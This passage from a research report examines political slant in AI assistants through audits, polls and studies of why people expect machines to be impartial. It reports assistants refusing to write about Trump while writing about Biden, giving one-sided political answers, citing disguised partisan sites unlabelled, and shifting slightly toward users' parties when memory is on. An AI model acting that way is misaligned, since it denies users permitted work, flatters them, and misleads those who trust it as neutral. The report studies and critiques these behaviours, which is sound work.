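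That stability can be reconciled with the replication of the Post's test, in which a few lines of instructions changed the result several times over, because a reworded quiz still requires a verdict on every statement. Without the Post's instructions, a model could explain both positions without giving a verdict. Models often express different views in multiple-choice tests than in longer answers, so a consistent quiz score may be a poor guide to what a user reads.

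In an October 2026 study, the design studio Convovo asked two newer models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, using a forced-choice prompt that told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%. Local opinion had limited influence on these picks. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 cases in heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 cases in heavily Democratic ones.

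OpenAI replied that the study used a developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Evidence from real accounts partly supports this, since ChatGPT hardly ever recommended a candidate when 160 users asked it for voting advice that same autumn. A forced choice can reveal a preference that an assistant does not normally state, but it cannot measure how much that preference affects which facts and arguments the assistant presents.

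### Matching requests from opposite sides

In early 2023, Twitter users complained that ChatGPT would write a poem about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. Brookings confirmed this in mid-April, but by early May ChatGPT would write about Trump as well.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company automated this kind of comparison, using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In each pair, one request is written from a Democratic perspective and the other from a Republican one, but both are for the same kind of work, such as a persuasive essay on health care, a story, a joke or an assessment of the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two replies showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model being tested had refused either request.

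Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, which combines depth, engagement and evidence, followed by Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. Acknowledging the other side was much rarer, occurring in 46% of Opus 4.1's replies and 35% of Sonnet 4.5's. These low rates are less of a concern because many of the requests were for one-sided texts. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

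Small differences between these scores mean little. Anthropic ran its own models, Grok and Llama with their companies' standing instructions but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect the result. An Anthropic model also graded Anthropic's products against their rivals. Anthropic checked the grading by having GPT-5 judge some of the same pairs, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Agreement between models is stronger evidence of consistency than of accuracy, because models trained on similar text may miss the same faults.

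The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of replies that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one reply only said that the issue was complex and that people saw it differently. In others, both replies helped but one argued its case more persuasively. Part of Llama's low score therefore depends on how neutrality is defined, and in particular on whether a polite evasion counts as fair treatment.

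Newer Claude models have scored close to the maximum. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The technical report for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives 98.3% without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to fairer handling of humorous stories and requests for persuasion. Scores this high make it hard to distinguish recent models with this test.

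They are also compatible with the Post's result for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this model was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions, yet it gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers in the Post's test. Most paired requests tell the model which side to write for, so they measure its willingness to argue for both sides and are a weaker test of what it volunteers when the user has not taken a side. A score of 94% also does not show which side fared worse in the other 6%.

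### OpenAI's graded prompts

OpenAI scores each answer separately. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics from party platforms and cultural disputes, with five versions of each topic that differ in political slant. In the neutral version on immigration, the user asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user says the country "is being invaded" and asks why the army is not there. OpenAI also wrote an example of a good answer to each prompt. A version of GPT-5 then checked each of the assistant's answers for the five forms of bias in OpenAI's definition and scored it from 0 (no bias) to 1.

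The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than they did. Even OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero. The models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones, a difference that a single average would not show.

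The overall score measures how much an answer breaks OpenAI's rules. A refusal, a left-wing opinion and a right-wing opinion can all raise it, so a high score does not show which side the answer favoured. OpenAI wrote the rules, built the grader and made the models it tested. It also designed the evaluation to help train its models, so a later model that scores better may simply have learned the rules better.

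OpenAI applied the same grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most of those responses would have had nothing to do with politics, and OpenAI did not publish the share that did. If one response in a hundred were political, the estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 1% of political answers, and if one in a thousand were, in up to 10%.

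### What models wrote about Swedish politics

People often ask assistants to write for them, and the text may be slanted even when the model would decline to state an opinion. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested this before Sweden's September 2026 election. They took 97 policy proposals from three online voter guides and added ten of their own. They combined each of the 107 proposals with each of 77 writing tasks, including speeches, opinion pieces and social media posts, and wrote neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions of each request. That made 24,717 Swedish prompts for each of six models, and 148,302 texts in total.

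Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text as entirely for the proposal, mostly for it, balanced, mostly against it, entirely against it, or a refusal. The researchers gave the first five labels the values 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and averaged them to find a model's position. On a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts entirely in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against, and refused three times. Leaving out the refusals, its position was

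(2 × 11 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 25 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also differed from the others on migration and crime. Its texts supported requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, scoring +1.22, while the other models averaged close to zero. GPT was the most cautious, with mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, compared with 9 for Grok.

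Each voter guide records how strongly the parties agree with a proposal, on a similar scale from −2 to +2, so Bruinsma and colleagues could calculate the average distance between a model and a party. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, though Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarises the result by placing five models in the middle of Swedish politics and describing Grok as deviating significantly.

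A model's distance from a party is a rough measure of its sympathy for that party. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text every time would score zero on every issue, so the party with the mildest views would be nearest to it, whatever those views were.

The neutral prompts also leaned towards agreement. One example asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which gives the writer little reason to oppose it. With this wording, no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue. The five models other than Grok gave almost as much support to repealing Sweden's gender recognition law (+0.79) as to adding a third legal gender (+0.83), though the two proposals have opposing aims. The gap between Grok and the others is therefore more informative than the position of any one model. The researchers have not finished checking the automatic labels against human judgement.

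Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American study, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the difference from their Swedish results reflects political context, because Sweden has higher taxes and a larger welfare state. A text that supports public health insurance might place a model on the left in the United States but in the centre in Sweden. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits this explanation, since it gave left-only answers to 70% of the Post's questions but was near the centre in the Swedish test. However, the two tests also differed in their tasks and scoring, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference is due to the country. The earlier finding that ChatGPT favoured Labour and Lula suggests that a lean to the left can also appear outside the United States.

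### The sources an assistant cites

When an assistant searches the web, a slant can come from the pages it finds. For this reason, OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation and treated the choice of sources as a separate system. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined which sources chatbots choose in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes how NewsGuard selected six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that look like local newspapers but have political backers. Among them were The Alaska Independent, owned by American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator, owned by a Republican-aligned group called One Nation. NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving the sites, then recorded which sources the chatbots cited and how they described them.

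Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7%, a partisan site was the only source named. The share of answers citing at least one such site ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so a single answer moves its rate by about four points. Because NewsGuard chose prompts that involved these sites, the overall rate does not apply to election questions in general. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that displays source ratings inside chatbots, so it profits from concern about unlabelled sources.

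Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more in the period. Even a search tool with no leaning would find more of their articles, so the gap alone doesn't show a preference for the left. An answer can also take a polling date from a partisan site without adopting its politics, so an audit of citations can't establish slant without a separate check of the text.

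The result also depends on which sources the auditor looks for. Grok cited the fewest lookalike newspapers, but in the Convovo study 39% of its answers drew on a Christian conservative voter guide and 23% on the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group. Both sources are openly conservative, so an audit that looks only for disguised partisan sources would miss them.

Some audits combine sources, slant and accuracy in one figure. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that experts judged 12,542 answers from four popular chatbots, and that an answer about the midterms had a 90% chance of a material flaw. A flaw could be a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. The 90% figure is a serious warning about quality, but it does not measure how common partisan lean was.

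### Tests in users' own accounts

The Princeton study of ChatGPT's memory used participants' own accounts instead of the API. According to the Center for Information Technology Policy, the 160 participants lived in five states with competitive Senate races and installed a browser extension that sent the questions for them. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local news.

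The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Any two answers differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers used the difference between the two memory-off answers as a baseline and checked whether answers with and without memory differed by more than that. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans) and were not told whether memory had been on.

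Memory increased the difference by 0.12 standard deviations over the baseline, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The shift towards the user's own party was about as small, and the researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone. A reader would be unlikely to notice effects this small in any single answer. Their importance depends on how many people ask such questions and on whether small shifts add up over months of conversation, which a four-day experiment could not establish.

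Even with memory off, a model can often see a user's name and approximate location, so the baseline was not completely impersonal. If those details also affect the answers, the comparison understates the full effect of personalisation. The comparison also measures only the change that memory causes, so the difference would be zero for an assistant that leans the same way for every user.

Researchers can also study personalisation without recruiting participants. *AI Pandering* (2026) audits ChatGPT and Grok by having language models pose as users with different politics and hold conversations with them. This makes it easy to vary one political trait at a time, but a simulated partisan who reveals her views in a few messages is a poor substitute for a person whose account contains a year of conversations about everyday matters. The Swedish study tested neither conversations nor accounts, but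 its researchers plan to look at users' histories next.

### What survives a change of method

Comparing the four best-known families of models across five tests produces no consistent ranking.

| Test and measure | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: even-handedness on paired requests | 89% | 94–95% | 97% | 96% |
| Schaul: answers with only left-leaning arguments | 80% | 43% | 7% | 40% |
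| Bruinsma and colleagues: Swedish issues with mostly balanced texts, out of 107 | 77 | 31 | 43 | 9 |
| Bot Mutiny: party of the candidate named when forced to choose | Democrat, 97% | not tested | not tested | Republican, 92% |
| Novaknown: answers citing a disguised partisan site | 70.8% | 50% | 41.7% | 29.2% |

GPT did worst of the four on the Post's questions and best on Swedish writing tasks. Grok was among the most even-handed models in paired requests, leaned left in the Post's test, and chose Republicans almost every time in Convovo's. Some of this variation reflects different versions, since the tests cover models from GPT-5 to GPT-6.1 and from Grok 4 to Grok 4.7. But the Post and the Swedish researchers both used Grok 4.3, which leaned left in the Post's test and stood to the right of its rivals in the Swedish one. These results are compatible because Grok also gave more right-leaning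 answers than any other model in the Post's test, which put it to the right of most competitors in both.

The evidence for the direction of the slant is stronger than the evidence for its size. When American tests find that a mainstream model other than Grok favours a side, it is usually the left, whether the test uses a quiz, short answers or a forced vote. After the critic of the Post's test removed the instructions and the fringe questions, GPT-5.5's answers still leaned left, though mostly as a mild preference within answers that covered both sides, and the lean in Claude's answers was much weaker. The 80% figure did not hold up, and no other single percentage is well enough supported to replace it.

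The evidence supports a narrower claim about slant in assistants than the one made in headlines. Under ordinary conditions, the better-tested models usually give both sides of a current American political dispute, and some tend to treat the left's side a little more favourably. There is less evidence for other countries and for long conversations. There is also little evidence for requests that never mention politics, such as a summary of a news story, where auditors would find slant harder to detect.

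The findings also go out of date quickly. ChatGPT's refusal to write about Trump disappeared within a few months, and companies have since replaced the models in the Post's test. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends asking models the same wide range of questions every day or week, which would reveal changes that companies do not announce. This monitoring is expensive, and independent audits of newer models are still scarce. Convovo's forced-choice test covers two newer models, but no published audit appears to have asked the models released in autumn 2026 the Post's questions, with or without the word limit.

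## How many people think AI assistants are impartial

Polls of the general public mostly count against the claim that users see AI assistants as impartial, though interviews with people who use chatbots every week partly support it. That claim is the first premise of the common argument that slant misleads people. If most people already expected a mild slant, it would mislead few of them.

### Polls of the general public

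In June 2026 a polling firm asked 2,585 American voters how much they trusted AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. According to The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 29% answered "not very much" and 28% "not at all", so 57% had little or no trust. Voters over 65 were the most doubtful, but 54% of those aged 18 to 29 also had little or no trust.

People elsewhere are wary too. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on a survey in more than 40 markets, reports that 20% of the public trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. If people saw chatbots as a neutral alternative to a partisan press, we would expect more of them to trust news from chatbots than news in general.

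Several polls, however, ask only about accuracy. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 US adults, 9% had strong confidence in the facts they get from AI, chatbots or search results, and 49% had little or none. For Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), pollsters asked 1,892 registered voters whether AI tools or the candidates themselves gave more accurate information about candidates. The candidates were chosen by 36% and AI tools by 14%, while 14% rated the two equally and 36% thought neither was accurate. Hardly anyone can believe that candidates are impartial about themselves, so voters who chose them may have reasoned that a candidate knows her own position on tariffs better than a chatbot does. That reasoning would not show whether they think the chatbot takes sides.

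The Center Square's question at least mentions bias, but it combines bias with truthfulness. A voter who finds AI even-handed but full of mistakes might therefore answer "not very much". The 57% includes an unknown number of people who have no complaint about impartiality.

Polls that ask about bias alone are rare. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, published in the newsletter anchorchange, describes one that the newsletter's author ran in spring 2026 with the Rainey Center, a US policy organisation. About half of voters believed that AI tools are biased, and 40% of that half, or about a fifth of all voters, thought the bias was liberal. The newsletter does not report separate figures for the remaining voters who think AI is unbiased and those who have no opinion, so the share who consider it impartial is at most about half and may be much lower.

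### Users and non-users

This report is about users' trust in AI assistants, but polls of the public include many people who have never used a chatbot. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

"User" seems to have a narrow meaning here. The overall figure of 20% comes out right only if users make up about a tenth of respondents:

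0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% = 19.7%

The share of respondents who get news from chatbots in a given week is also a tenth, so the 44% probably describes people who use chatbots for news. Someone who uses them only for spreadsheets probably counts as a non-user. In the United States, that would put most chatbot users in the sceptical group, because Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found that only 27% of them get news this way.

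Even among people who get news from chatbots, only 44% say they trust it. Comparing this figure with the 37% of the whole public who trust most news does not show that chatbot users prefer chatbots to the press. People who get news from chatbots follow the news unusually closely, and they may also trust newspapers more than average.

The Rainey Center poll found a higher figure. Among voters who already use AI for political information, 59% said they trust what they get. Only 9% of voters had ever used it to learn about politics or decide how to vote, so in a poll of 1,000 people, the 59% would be based on about 90 respondents.

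None of this shows whether using chatbots makes people trust them. Distrust does keep some people away. In the Pew Research Center survey, 45% of non-users cited doubts about accuracy as a major reason for not using chatbots, though more cited lack of interest (60%) or worries about personal information (54%). The Reuters Institute also found that countries with more trust in chatbots use them more for news, and that this link is much stronger than for social media. Its explanation is that people choose to ask a chatbot for news but come across news on social media while doing something else.

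Trust could also grow with use. Someone who has often had good help with spreadsheets may come to believe what the same assistant writes about tariffs. Being young or interested in news could make people more willing both to try chatbots and to trust them. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to separate these explanations. If the pattern arises mostly because people who distrust assistants avoid them, users will appear trusting regardless of how well the assistants perform.

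### What regular users say

Interviews address impartiality more directly. For *Action, Ease & Personalization*, the Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 53 people in the United States and India in October 2025. All used chatbots at least weekly and followed current events at least somewhat closely. They shared their screens, showed how they used chatbots and talked through old conversations.

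Some of CNTI's interviewees worried that chatbots were biased, while others thought them less biased than other sources. Many of the Indian interviewees saw them as neutral aggregators. Hardly anyone on either side knew much about how chatbots work. CNTI doesn't report how many people held each view, because a sample recruited for variety can't show how common a view is.

The conservative media-monitoring group MRC (2026) read these interviews as evidence that users do not recognise slant, quoting CNTI's finding that interviewees generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media. But people can generally trust a source and still suspect it of bias, and some of CNTI's interviewees did suspect chatbots of bias. MRC's reading fits only the interviewees who thought chatbots were less biased.

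A smaller study at Northwestern University found more agreement. Its researchers interviewed 20 people, all of whom preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), a CJR article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reports that participants described AI platforms as more convenient and less biased, but it does not say how many of the 20 mentioned bias. People who have already switched to AI for news are also the most likely to view it favourably.

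The praise in both studies was comparative. CNTI's interviewees complained of bias, commercial motives and sensationalism in the news media, except in the outlets they relied on. Someone with that view can call a chatbot less biased than the press without believing it is neutral. When asked, almost none of the interviewees could explain how they judged a news outlet's credibility, and their answers tended to be vague remarks about political slant.

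The users also liked features unrelated to slant, such as chatbots' short sentences, bullet points, friendly tone, and lack of advertisements and paywalls. They could ask for a simpler explanation or more background, and some felt able to ask questions that would have embarrassed them in front of a person. These features help explain why users forgave chatbots for wrong answers, but whether the same features make chatbots seem fairer is a question for psychologists.

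Citations affected trust more directly. Northwestern's participants scanned answers for names such as CNN or the New York Times, often without opening the links. Some called this a "transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it. CNTI's interviewees reasoned similarly. But an assistant can cite a fair article and still pick only the facts that suit one side. The inference is even less reliable when the reader does not know the source, and in NewsGuard's test nearly half of the chatbots' answers cited a partisan site that looks like a local newspaper.

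CNTI found that the interviewees checked answers when the stakes were high, as with a legal procedure, or when an answer contradicted what they already believed. Several asked two chatbots the same question. Comparing the answers would catch an error that only one chatbot made, but two chatbots with the same slant would appear to confirm each other.

### Doubting AI and using the answer

Much of the conflict between polls and interviews may arise because people judge AI in general differently from an answer on their screen. A poll question about AI can bring to mind job losses, data centres and the companies involved. In a CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69% of Americans said they trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users. Someone who shares that distrust can still find nothing wrong with an assistant's answer about the minimum wage.

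Users keep using chatbots despite doubts about their accuracy. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Participants in Northwestern's study also knew the answers were imperfect but thought the convenience was worth it. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 58% of chatbot users said chatbots make them better informed, and only 10% said chatbots make them less informed.

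*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), a January 2025 survey of 500 American users, had earlier found the same mixture of respect and distrust. About half thought the model they used was smarter than they were, but 21% had at some point felt manipulated by one.

A third of the people in the Reuters Institute's survey who get news from chatbots ask them to assess whether a news source is reliable. This use ranks highly in Turkey and Hong Kong, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where people trust the news less. People who ask a chatbot to judge a newspaper probably don't think the chatbot is the more biased of the two. But their requests may reflect convenience or a wish for a second opinion more than a settled belief in the chatbot's neutrality.

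*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias when researchers showed them AI answers on contentious topics. The researchers had asked these participants to look for slant, which most users never do.

### Differences by party and brand

When American audits find a slant, it usually favours the left, so Republicans have more reason than Democrats to distrust assistants. Yet polls that divide their results by party show slightly more distrust among Democrats. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of 1,000 adults said they would not be comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. A Harris Poll reported by Axios (2026) asked whether people's opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

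| Response | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI for accurate and unbiased political information (The Center Square) | 39% | 34% | 28% |
| Not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate (Verasight) | 59% | 63% | 67% |
| Very unlikely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates (Caucus AI) | 54% | 60% | 68% |
| Opinion of AI has become more positive (Axios) | 44% | 35% | not given |

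The Center Square describes its figures as the share who trust AI "a great deal". The figures probably also include a milder answer, since otherwise almost nobody would have chosen anything between a great deal and not very much. The gaps between the parties are small, and the one Verasight found is within the margin of error, but Republicans are the most favourable group in every row.

Republicans may still see a leftward slant, since a person could believe that ChatGPT leans left and trust it more than the newspapers. Their answers may reflect their view of AI as a whole, and Axios suggests that President Trump's enthusiasm for it has reassured some of them. Independents are the least favourable group in all three polls that report their answers, but they seem to distrust most political sources. In the Caucus AI survey, 56% of them said that neither AI tools nor candidates were accurate.

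Pollsters seem to have published almost nothing on how perceived bias varies by brand, or by brand and respondents' party together. They usually ask about "AI", and most respondents who have a product in mind are probably thinking of ChatGPT. The Pew Research Center found that in February 2026, 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, 24% used Gemini, 8% used Grok and 6% used Claude. Grok and GPT named opposite parties' candidates in forced-choice tests, so a single question about AI could combine the views of people who have seen quite different answers.

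### Who holds the view

The claim that the public thinks AI assistants are impartial is false in the United States, where about half of voters say that AI tools are biased and others may have no opinion. No one has tested whether chatbot users as a whole believe this. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that some regular users, especially those who get news from chatbots and are unhappy with the press, think chatbots are less biased than the alternatives. The size of this group has not been measured, but if the Reuters Institute's figures for trust are any guide, it may be less than half of the people who use chatbots for news.

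These are also the people most likely to get a slanted answer, and their number is uncertain. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of adults used chatbots for information on the midterms. The Center for Information Technology Policy notes that other ways of asking produce estimates of up to 40%. Haner reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. If new users are less enthusiastic than early ones, the average user may become more sceptical even if nobody changes their mind.

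Chatbot polls also miss a larger audience. In the Pew Research Center survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. As anchorchange points out, many of them would not say they had asked an AI about politics, because they think they just searched Google. Their opinion of "AI tools" may have little effect on how they read a summary about tariffs, and a poll about trust in chatbots does not measure whether they think that summary is neutral.

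## Why people expect machines to be impartial

In interviews, some people who use chatbots every week called them less biased than the press, though hardly any knew how chatbots work. Their opinion probably came partly from what they already believed about machines. The best-known account of such beliefs is the machine heuristic, which a communication researcher proposed more than a decade before ChatGPT to explain how people judge websites.

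### From cue to judgement

Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, asked how young people decide what to believe online, where a story may have passed through a newspaper, a newsgroup and a friend's email before it reaches them. Readers can't practically check every source, so they rely on surface features of the medium. The model's name stands for four groups of features: modality (text, sound or pictures), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity and navigability.

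A feature influences belief by giving the reader a cue that calls up a general rule she already holds, and she judges the content by that rule. For instance, the length of a message can call up the rule that long arguments are strong, and a hurried reader will then think the argument is strong without having followed it. With machines, the cue is any sign that a computer did the work, and the rule, known as the machine heuristic, is that computers are objective and have no ideology. A reader who applies this rule to a page of headlines will conclude that nobody slanted the selection.

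All this happens only if she notices the cue, has the rule ready in memory and finds it relevant. Sundar adds that people usually apply such rules without being aware of it, and can say afterwards only that the content seemed credible. If so, asking users why they trust an assistant will not reveal much, and researchers have to change the cue and see whether the judgement changes.

The original evidence came from an experiment in which Sundar and Clifford Nass showed people identical online news stories and told them the stories had been chosen by news editors, the computer, other users or the participants themselves. Participants rated the stories as better when the computer had supposedly chosen them than when editors had. Sundar's explanation was that they probably assumed the computer was free from ideological bias. But participants rated the stories' quality, not their bias, and they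 gave the highest ratings when the stories had supposedly been chosen by other users, who are hardly objective. The computer also only selected stories, whereas an assistant writes its own answers, which leaves much more room for slant.

### Accurate but rigid

Molina and Sundar (2024), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, distinguish a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative one, the belief that machines cannot make nuanced, subjective judgements. The belief that machines are free of ideology belongs with the positive heuristic. One person can hold both beliefs, and trust a machine to count votes but not to say which candidate deserves them. Such a person might trust an AI assistant more when it estimates how a tariff affects prices than when it discusses whether the higher prices are worth paying.

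*Machine heuristic* (Yang and Sundar, 2024) turned the idea into a questionnaire. The researchers wrote possible items based on their own definition of the concept and open-ended answers from 270 people. They gave these items to 448 people, looked for items whose answers rose and fell together, and checked the resulting structure on another 411. The result was a seven-item scale that measures how strongly a person holds the heuristic, and six groups of labels for machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. The statistical model treats answers to the seven items as effects of the belief and the labels as its components.

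Only one of the six groups is about fairness, and at least two are unflattering. Yang and Sundar trace the heuristic to an old assumption that machines perform better than people. Someone might therefore score highly because she thinks machines are fast and expert, even if she has no opinion about whether they are impartial.

Which form people apply depends partly on what they think of other people. Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence* describes how Molina and Sundar asked 676 Americans to help test a system for moderating social media. Each participant saw one of four posts and learned whether the system had flagged it as hate speech or a sign of suicidal thoughts, and whether AI, a human or both had made the decision. People who distrusted other humans trusted the AI more, as did conservatives. The researchers suggest this may be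 because conservatives distrust the mainstream media and social media companies. If so, their trust in the AI partly reflects distrust of whoever else might do the moderating, though the result agrees with polls in which Republicans were slightly more favourable to AI than Democrats.

In Molina and Sundar's study, experienced users of information technology trusted the AI less because they believed machines miss the nuances of language. This is a reason to doubt that familiarity alone makes people see machines as impartial, but the measure was of experience with technology in general, taken before most people had used a chatbot for long.

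The two forms also affect trust in machines that judge political claims. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, showed 291 US adults either a human or an automated fact-checker. It checked evidence, looked for tell-tale features of fake news or used an undisclosed method. The positive and negative heuristics both predicted how much people trusted it. The negative heuristic came to mind more often when the system weighed evidence, although people understood that method better than the search for tell-tale features. An assistant that sets out the case for and against a tariff also appears to weigh evidence, so it may raise the same doubt.

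### Motives, equal treatment and tone

The machine heuristic describes what people assume about machines but doesn't explain why they assume it. One possible reason is that a machine has nothing to gain. It has no career, party or vote, so readers have less cause to suspect it of pushing a view. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) tested this in *Receptive to AI*, using messages that opposed the reader's own position. In one experiment, 457 people read a text about universal health care credited to either ChatGPT or another participant. In another, with 449 people, the human source was an expert. The text was the same whichever source people saw.

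| Comparison | Bias | Intent to persuade | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and another participant | 4.14 and 4.64 | 5.17 and 5.59 | 6.16 and 5.30 |
| ChatGPT and an expert | 4.21 and 5.06 | 5.26 and 6.54 | 6.35 and 5.82 |

The gap between ChatGPT and the human in perceived intent to persuade was about three times as wide when the human was an expert, as we would expect if people discount sources that have a position to defend. But readers still thought ChatGPT had some intent to persuade them, and rated it only a little below that of a fellow participant. They also thought ChatGPT was better informed than either human, so several beliefs were involved. Tormala's own explanation, in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, is that people assume an AI is not trying to win them over, has no built-in bias and can draw on a great deal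 of information.

In two further experiments, Lu and colleagues compared AI with a social media influencer and with an advocacy group. Influencers and advocacy groups work to persuade people, so almost any source would look disinterested beside them. A more informative experiment would keep the source a machine and vary the motives behind it, for example by telling half the readers that the company that made it had lobbied for higher tariffs. Those readers should find the same answer more biased if people think machines are impartial because they lack a motive, but the news about the company should matter little if people think calculation is objective in itself.

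People may also expect a machine to apply the same rule to everyone. In a study of decisions that could discriminate, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people thought algorithms were less likely than humans to be biased, because they thought algorithms were more likely to treat everyone equally. Members of stigmatised groups thought so too. This belief made people more willing to accept stereotypes and less willing to act against outcomes that might be discriminatory.

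An assistant that treats everyone the same can still take a political side, because it can give everyone the same one-sided answer. Researchers could separate the belief that an assistant treats everyone the same from the belief that it has no motives by telling people that it adapts its answers to each user. That should make it seem less impartial to people who hold the first belief, but not necessarily to people who hold only the second.

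Neither belief depends on what the answer looks like, but the writing may matter too. *Irresponsible Counselors* blames an encyclopedic tone for an illusion of neutrality. It adds that assistants present their answers as summaries of existing perspectives and lack the visible signs of race, gender and class that a human adviser has. A user can easily take such an answer for the consensus view. This argument is plausible, but it is not an experimental result. Sundar's example of length suggests a similar effect, since a long, orderly answer might seem thorough to a reader who has not checked what it omits.

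Tone cannot account for the differences that Lu and colleagues found, because everyone in each comparison read the same words. Another experiment suggests that the words themselves matter. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved readers' views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and whether the label credited an AI or a human made no significant difference. The experiment measured persuasion, though, and a message can persuade without seeming neutral. The same design would work for perceived neutrality if researchers also varied the style, so that some readers saw a chatty, opinionated answer labeled as an AI's and others an encyclopedic one labeled as a person's.

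The machine's good reputation may also depend on whom people compare it with. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), 1,502 US adults judged health advice attributed to a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants rated the human nurse's advice as more credible than that of either AI. But the more sceptical of medicine they were, the more competent they thought the AI nurse and the less competent the human one. Far fewer people admire the press than admire nurses, so a machine may look better when compared with journalists, regardless of its own merits.

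Landrum and colleagues used neutral, conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning versions of one scenario, about a woman deciding whether to freeze her eggs. The wording affected how politically biased people thought the advice was, and this effect did not differ significantly between the human and AI sources. If these readers expected machines to be neutral, they still responded to the slant of the text.

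### Happy white faces, unhappy Black ones

People can also miss a bias that is in plain view. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) made 12 versions of a prototype that classified facial expressions and tested them on 769 people across three experiments. They showed participants the kind of pictures the system had supposedly learned from. In one version, all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy ones Black, so a system trained on them could easily treat race as a sign of mood. In another, every face was white, so the system would have had no training on faces of other races.

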